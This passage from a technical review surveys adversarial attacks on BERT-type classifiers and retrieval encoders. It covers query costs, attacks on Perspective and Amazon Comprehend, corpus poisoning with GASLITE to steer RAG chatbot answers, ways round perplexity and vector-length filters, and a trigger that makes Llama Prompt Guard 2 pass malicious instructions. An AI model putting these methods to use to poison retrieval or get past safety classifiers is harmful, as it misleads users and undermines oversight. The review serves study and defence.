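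TextGrad draws 20 texts in each of its 20 steps, so each attempt takes 400 forward and backward runs. It usually succeeds within one or two attempts, and it doesn't have to blend embeddings from the entire vocabulary. BBA needs no gradients, only the victim's outputs, but it took more than twice as long as TextGrad, perhaps because it also has to keep updating its own model of which changes are likely to work.

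Hou and colleagues also criticise GBDA for using a lot of memory. Its table for a 256-token review has 7.8 million weights, which take up about 31 megabytes at four bytes each. The optimiser stores two more numbers per weight and the gradient one, which brings the total to about 125 megabytes. Ten sets of blends, each the same size as the table, add about 310 megabytes. The attacker also has to store the victim, the language model and the intermediate results that both need for the backward pass. This is far more memory than TextFooler needs, but it doesn't require unusual equipment, since the later tests of GBDA ran on a 16-gigabyte card.

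These times exclude preparation. GBDA's extra language model, a surrogate or a generator may take hours to train, although the attacker can reuse each for many texts.

### Query fees and rate limits

Against a hosted classifier, the number of queries can matter more than computing time. The next table uses the published query counts for BERT on AG News and, for OASIS, its query limit per text. It also uses two invented figures for the service, a charge of $1 per 1,000 texts and a maximum rate of five texts per second.

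| Attack | Queries per text | Fee | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | up to 1,000 | up to $1.00 | up to 200 seconds |
| TextFooler | 357 | $0.36 | 71 seconds |
| BERT-Attack | 213 | $0.21 | 43 seconds |
| GBDA transferred from GPT-2 | 107 | $0.11 | 21 seconds |
| One finished sentence, no feedback | 1 | $0.001 | 0.2 seconds |

At these rates, fees would hardly stop anyone with a few texts to disguise. They would matter to a spammer who wants a different version of every message, because 100,000 texts at 357 queries each would cost about $36,000. Longer texts also cost more because they take more queries. TextFooler used an average of 4,403 queries per fake-news article, which would take nearly 15 minutes at five queries a second and more than an hour at one.

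A rate limit slows every attack that needs feedback, but an attacker can spread the queries over several accounts. The model's owner could also look for many near-identical texts submitted in a short time. Moraffah and Liu argue that their sentence-level attack, with up to 1,000 queries per text, would escape defences that count queries, because word-swapping attacks that use a similar number of queries do. They don't test this, and it depends largely on the threshold, which could be set below 1,000 because few ordinary users submit that many versions of one review.

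### Tests on deployed services

Claims that an attack works in practice often rest on tests of models that researchers downloaded or trained themselves. Guo and colleagues write that their transfer results make it practical to attack real systems, but every model they attacked in that test was a fine-tuned checkpoint from the TextAttack library. Anyone can download those weights, so an attacker would have white-box access to them. Moraffah and Liu cite Microsoft Azure as a service that returns class probabilities, but they tested their attack on BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet classifiers, not on Azure.

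| Attack | Feedback from the victim | Victims | Deployed service |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger (2018) | Scores | Commercial sentiment and toxicity services | Yes |
| DistFlip (2019) | None | Google's Perspective | Yes |
| GBDA transfer (2021) | Predicted class | BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, XLNet | No |
| Grey-box generator (2021) | None after training | BERT, as a transfer test | No |
| S2B2 (2024) | Probabilities | BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet | No |
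| OASIS (2026) | Predicted class | DistilBERT, Qwen2.5 and older networks | No |

A checkpoint is easier to attack than a service because it accepts unlimited queries, returns exact scores and never changes. The company running a service may correct spelling before classifying a text, round the scores, combine several models or replace the model during an attack.

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) successfully attacked commercial services without knowing how their models were designed. It used the services' confidence scores to find important words, then misspelled them or replaced them with similar words. Its best-known result is a 100% success rate on IMDB reviews against Amazon's Comprehend, in 4.61 seconds per review and with 97% similarity to the originals. This is also its most favourable result, and it comes from one service and one dataset.

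Gil and colleagues used less help to attack Perspective, a Google service that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic. They ran DistFlip on 136 toxic comments until their own surrogate model no longer classified them as toxic, and only then sent them to Perspective. Changing about five letters per comment lowered the average probability from 0.90 to 0.67. In one example, changing "sucks" to "xuxks" lowered it from 0.93 to 0.22.

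They report that the attack changed Perspective's label for 42% of the comments. They count a comment as toxic if it scores above 0.7, non-toxic below 0.3 and uncertain in between. A move from toxic to uncertain counts as a success, so a fall from 0.71 to 0.69 would be enough. Whether such a comment gets published depends on what the website does with uncertain cases. If it sends them to a moderator, the attack may achieve nothing, because people still recognise the insult. In a separate check, five annotators judged 87.6% of attacked toxic sentences to be toxic, compared with 89.8% of unaltered ones. This check used a version of DistFlip that normally changes more letters than the one tested on Perspective, so it should have been a harder test for readers.

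Both tests date from before most companies could have adopted BERT, and Google did not publish the model behind Perspective, so the results are evidence about the services of 2018 and 2019, not about BERT-type classifiers. Xu and colleagues later attacked GPT-3.5, a commercial model, using only its answers. However, GPT-3.5 is a general-purpose text generator that had been instructed to classify, and the attackers wrote those instructions themselves.

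## From 2023: gradient attacks on BERT-based search systems

Search systems also use BERT-type models, but to compare texts instead of classifying them. An attacker can publish a new passage that the system ranks highly for other people's queries. This attack, which researchers call corpus poisoning, changes the collection of texts but not the model or its training data.

### From a class boundary to the middle of many queries

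In dense retrieval, an encoder turns every passage in a collection into a single vector, often by averaging the final vectors of its tokens. When a user enters a query, the system encodes that too and returns the k passages with the most similar vectors. If E_q encodes queries and E_p encodes passages, the similarity is usually a dot product:

sim(q, p) = E_q(q) · E_p(p)

Some systems instead use cosine similarity, which ignores the lengths of the vectors. Many chatbots find documents this way and add the best matches to their prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

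To fool a classifier, an attacker pushes an existing text across the boundary between two classes. In a search system there is no boundary to cross and no original text to preserve. The attacker's passage has to be closer to a query than the passage currently in k-th place. Attackers usually can't read the whole collection, so they don't know how close that is. They therefore look for the passage a with the highest average similarity to a sample of queries Q:

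maximise, over a, (1/|Q|) × [sum over q in Q of E_q(q) · E_p(a)]

The average dot product between a passage's embedding E_p(a) and the query vectors equals the dot product of E_p(a) with the average query vector, or centroid, so an attacker can target many queries with one passage by optimizing it against the centroid.

Suppose two queries have the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and each has a relevant passage with the same vector, which gives it a dot-product score of 1. An adversarial passage at (3, 1) scores 3 for both queries and outranks both relevant passages, mainly because its vector is long. Under cosine similarity it scores about 0.95 for each query, so it ranks below the relevant passage but can still appear high in a list of ten results.

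### Passages written with HotFlip's estimate

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, searched for adversarial passages with HotFlip's estimate, using similarity in place of the loss. Each passage had 50 tokens and started as ordinary text from the collection. At each of 5,000 steps, the attack picked a random position, used the gradient to shortlist 100 replacement tokens, measured the actual similarity for each and kept the best. To produce several passages, the attack clustered similar queries and wrote one passage per cluster. It needed white-box access to the encoder and a large set of real queries.

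The main test used Natural Questions, a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages with 3,452 test queries that the attack had not used. An attack succeeded on a query if at least one inserted passage reached the top 20 results. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran the same code for *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*. Each cell gives the original success rate, then the one from the rerun, in percent. Contriever was trained without labelled query-passage pairs, and Contriever-MS is a version fine-tuned on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with real search queries.

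| Encoder | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 / 80.1 | 98.1 / 97.2 | 99.4 / 99.2 |
| Contriever-MS | 0.5 / 48.4 | 52.5 / 84.0 | 80.9 / 96.0 |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.8 / 1.3 | 18.8 / 7.0 |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0 / 0.0 | 10.6 / 7.0 | 28.3 / 24.4 |
| ANCE | 1.0 / 1.0 | 14.7 / 14.3 | 34.3 / 34.5 |

With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, the original attack succeeded on at least half of the queries against every encoder in the table.

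Li and colleagues suspect that the original 0.5% for Contriever-MS is a typing error. That can't be the whole explanation, because the other Contriever-MS figures are also much lower in the original, and Zhong and colleagues report the 80.9% again in a separate experiment on passage length. A difference in the code or the downloaded model seems more likely. Either way, fine-tuning Contriever protects it much less than the original results implied.

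Both groups also attacked MS MARCO, but those results may rest on very few queries. Li and colleagues list 6,980 test queries, yet all five of their repeated success rates with 50 passages (97.7%, 95.3%, 4.7%, 25.6% and 11.6%) are multiples of 1/43 after rounding. This would be very unlikely unless the test used only 43 queries.

When they repeated the attack, it took about four hours per passage on one graphics processor. They cut this to 15 minutes by computing one gradient for the average query vector instead of a separate gradient for each query. The two calculations are equivalent for dot products, so the change doesn't reduce accuracy.

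The passages also work on new queries and new collections. Zhong and colleagues inserted 50 passages written for Natural Questions into other collections, where they reached the top 20 results for 94.1% of financial questions and 69.6% of queries on a collection of arguments. However, this test used Contriever, by far the easiest encoder to attack.

The passages rarely work on a different encoder. Zhong and colleagues measured success rates below 0.5% even between the two versions of Contriever, and most of the rates in the later study were 0.0%. Transfer attacks on classifiers did much better, at least when the attacker could keep trying new sentences. One likely reason is that a damaged text is easily misclassified when there are only two or four classes, whereas a passage has to outrank millions of others.

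An attacker may not need any real queries. When Li and colleagues targeted the centroid of the passages instead, adding passages equal to 0.01% of the collection gave success rates above 80% against both versions of Contriever. In their smaller collection, which has 8,674 passages, 0.01% is about one passage. The same attack had little effect on DPR or Dragon+, a more recent encoder.

### GASLITE

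Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, point out a practical weakness in the attack by Zhong and colleagues: it doesn't account for the fact that its chosen tokens, like GBDA's, can change when they are written out as text. In their tests on the encoder E5, where each passage was converted to text and targeted a single query, the attack got the passage into the top 10 for only 35% of queries. Copying the query into the passage worked for 59%.

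Their own attack, GASLITE, rejects tokens that would change in this conversion. It also averages the gradient over 50 slightly altered versions of the passage, so the estimate depends less on a single point, and uses each averaged gradient to swap tokens at up to 20 positions. In a test on E5, removing the tokenisation check lowered the success rate from 84.6% to 74.4%, and removing the averaging lowered it to 71.2%.

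A GASLITE passage is a fixed message that the attacker wants people to see, followed by 100 optimised tokens. The attacker has the encoder's weights and a sample of queries but can't read the collection. If the attacker knows the exact query, one passage ranks first every time on all nine encoders tested.

A more realistic attacker knows only the topic of the queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight topics from MS MARCO, such as Harry Potter and mortgages, and used half of the queries on each to build the attack and the other half to test it. They also tried to target queries on any subject, using 25,000 sample queries. The table shows the percentage of unseen queries for which an inserted passage reached the top 10.

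| Encoder | Similarity | One topic, 1 passage | One topic, 10 passages | Any subject, 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 99.9 | 100.0 | 93.6 |
| Contriever-MS | Dot product | 99.2 | 99.9 | 53.9 |
| ANCE | Dot product | 29.2 | 61.0 | 12.9 |
| MPNet, dot-product version | Dot product | 24.7 | 55.6 | 5.7 |
| Arctic | Cosine | 51.4 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| E5 | Cosine | 42.6 | 70.4 | 9.5 |
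| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 17.0 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 12.4 | 37.9 | 0.9 |
| MPNet, cosine version | Cosine | 5.0 | 26.5 | 0.5 |

Ten passages among 8.8 million are therefore enough to reach most queries on a topic for six of the nine encoders. Some of the unseen queries closely resemble ones the attacker had, which makes the test easier. On the 30% of queries least like the attacker's sample, the success rate fell from 64% to 57% for iPhones and from 72% to 59% for mortgages, so near-duplicates explain only a small part of the result.

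Manipulating results for queries on every subject is much harder, except against Contriever. Earlier studies often tested their attacks on Contriever, so their results probably exaggerate the danger to other encoders.

Ben-Tov and Sharif conclude that dot-product encoders are more vulnerable than cosine ones, but the evidence outside the Contriever family is weak. With ten passages, the other two dot-product encoders average 58% and the five cosine encoders 52%. They also suggest that encoders are easier to attack if they give unrelated texts similar vectors, as E5 does and MiniLM does not. This makes sense because one passage can then be close to many queries, but the evidence is a correlation across a few models.

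The October 2025 conference version includes GTE-ModernBERT, an encoder built on ModernBERT. It was about as vulnerable to topic attacks as the nine older encoders were on average, and GASLITE again reached the top 10 for every known query.

White-box access is also easier to get for search systems than for many classifiers. Search systems often run a public encoder without fine-tuning it, so anyone can download the exact weights. For example, OpenWebUI, a popular chat application, uses the public MiniLM by default.

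### Who reads the passage

Many attacks on classifiers count a success even when the edit has changed the text's correct label. Attacks on search systems mostly avoid this problem because the attacker's passage is new and has no original label to keep. If a string of unrelated words ranks above relevant passages, the encoder has made a mistake. The encoder also ranks the passage before any person sees it, so clumsy wording doesn't keep it out of the results, and an attacker who only wants to ruin a search system can use gibberish.

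An attacker who wants to spread a message needs readers to understand at least part of the passage. Zhong and colleagues started each passage with a fixed conspiracy claim. Against Contriever on Natural Questions, ten such passages reached the top 20 for 59.6% of queries, compared with 98.1% for passages without a message. They infer that users would see the claim after two or three queries, but this assumes that people read all 20 results. Anyone who did would also see the nonsense after the claim and might distrust the page.

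In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model reads the search results and the user may see only its answer. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested their attack in this setting by loading the Harry Potter books into OpenWebUI and adding ten GASLITE passages that called Potter self-absorbed. At least one passage reached the top three results for 65% of 20 questions about how the books portray him, but only 35% of the chatbot's answers became negative, so retrieving a passage often did not make the answer negative. Without the optimised tokens, the message reached the top three for 5% of questions and changed no answers. The questions suited the attack, since some were about the trait the passages described, such as whether Potter is egotistic.

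### Filters and limits on vector length

Unnatural text is easy for a machine to detect. Zhong and colleagues found that token probabilities from GPT-2 separated their passages from Wikipedia text almost perfectly. A perplexity filter also worked against ordinary GASLITE passages, even with a threshold that let every genuine passage through.

Ben-Tov and Sharif then adapted the attack to evade the filter. In one version they shortened the optimised part to 10 tokens, and in another they added perplexity to the objective to make the text more fluent. Both versions kept most of their success against E5 after filtering. Passages with low perplexity can still be nonsensical. One of the fluent passages contains the words "actor Will Smith has been cast David Gilway, who played Sirius in Harry Potter". A human moderator could still spot that, but only if someone checks new passages.

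Another defence targets long vectors. In tests by Li and colleagues, adversarial passages for Contriever had an average vector length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for ordinary ones. Zhong and colleagues proposed shortening any passage vector longer than a limit α:

clipped vector = E_p(p) × min(length, α) / length

Their published formula has this fraction upside down, which would make long vectors even longer, but the results fit the corrected version. With α = 1.75, the attack's success rate against Contriever fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, while the share of queries with a correct passage in the top 20 fell from 56.7% to 53.4%. The attacker had not prepared for this defence, though, and GASLITE's results on cosine encoders show that an attack can succeed without long vectors.

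Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a defence for Contriever-MS that filters out passages with unusually long vectors. They adapted GASLITE to penalise vector length, and the new passages reached the top 10 for 9.6% of queries despite the filter. Without the filter, the attack had succeeded on 99.9% of topic queries. The filter therefore still blocked most of the attack, although Ben-Tov and Sharif present the result as a way around it. A better-tuned attack might do more damage.

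Zhong and colleagues' attack failed against BM25, a standard keyword search method that scores passages by the words they share with the query. The attack produced passages of one repeated word, such as "what" 50 times, and none reached the top 20 results. Passages written for Contriever also failed against BM25. A system that requires a good score from both BM25 and a BERT-based model might be harder to poison, but they didn't test one.

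### One search scheme behind three attacks

HotFlip, universal triggers and GASLITE have different victims and aims, but they solve the same kind of problem. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, an open-source toolkit released in June 2026, write it in a general form. The attacker looks for a sequence of tokens t, placed between a fixed beginning p(i) and ending s(i), that minimises:

sum over i of L(M(p(i) + t + s(i)), y(i))

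M is the model, y(i) is the desired output for input i, and L measures how far the model is from producing it. Either p(i) or s(i) can be empty. The attacks fill in this formula differently:

| Attack | Tokens that change | Fixed text | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | Some tokens of one text | The rest of that text | A wrong class |
| Universal triggers | A short phrase | Every text in a batch | The same wrong class for all |
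| GASLITE | The end of a passage | The attacker's message | Similarity to the average query |

All three compute a gradient with respect to the token embeddings and use it to estimate which token swaps would help most. Each attack therefore requires a model that accepts the attacker's chosen tokens and allows gradients to be computed back to them. TROPT reports an error if a user combines a gradient method with a model that provides no gradients. Researchers have also applied the same scheme to generative chat models.

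The common form makes it easy to move a search method from one kind of model to another. In a small demonstration, Ben-Tov and Sharif used a gradient search to find one universal trigger for Llama Prompt Guard 2, a public classifier that detects malicious instructions. Adding the trigger made the classifier accept most malicious messages that were not used in the search.

This family of attacks needs gradients, but corpus poisoning in general does not. TROPT also includes methods that make random changes and keep those that improve the score. Ben-Tov and Sharif used one of these methods against an OpenAI encoder whose weights are private but which returns the vector for any text. Ten passages in a collection of 8 million reached the top 10 for most unseen queries about Harry Potter. The test covered a single topic, but it shows that keeping an encoder's weights secret may not be enough to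 prevent such attacks if anyone can query it for vectors.
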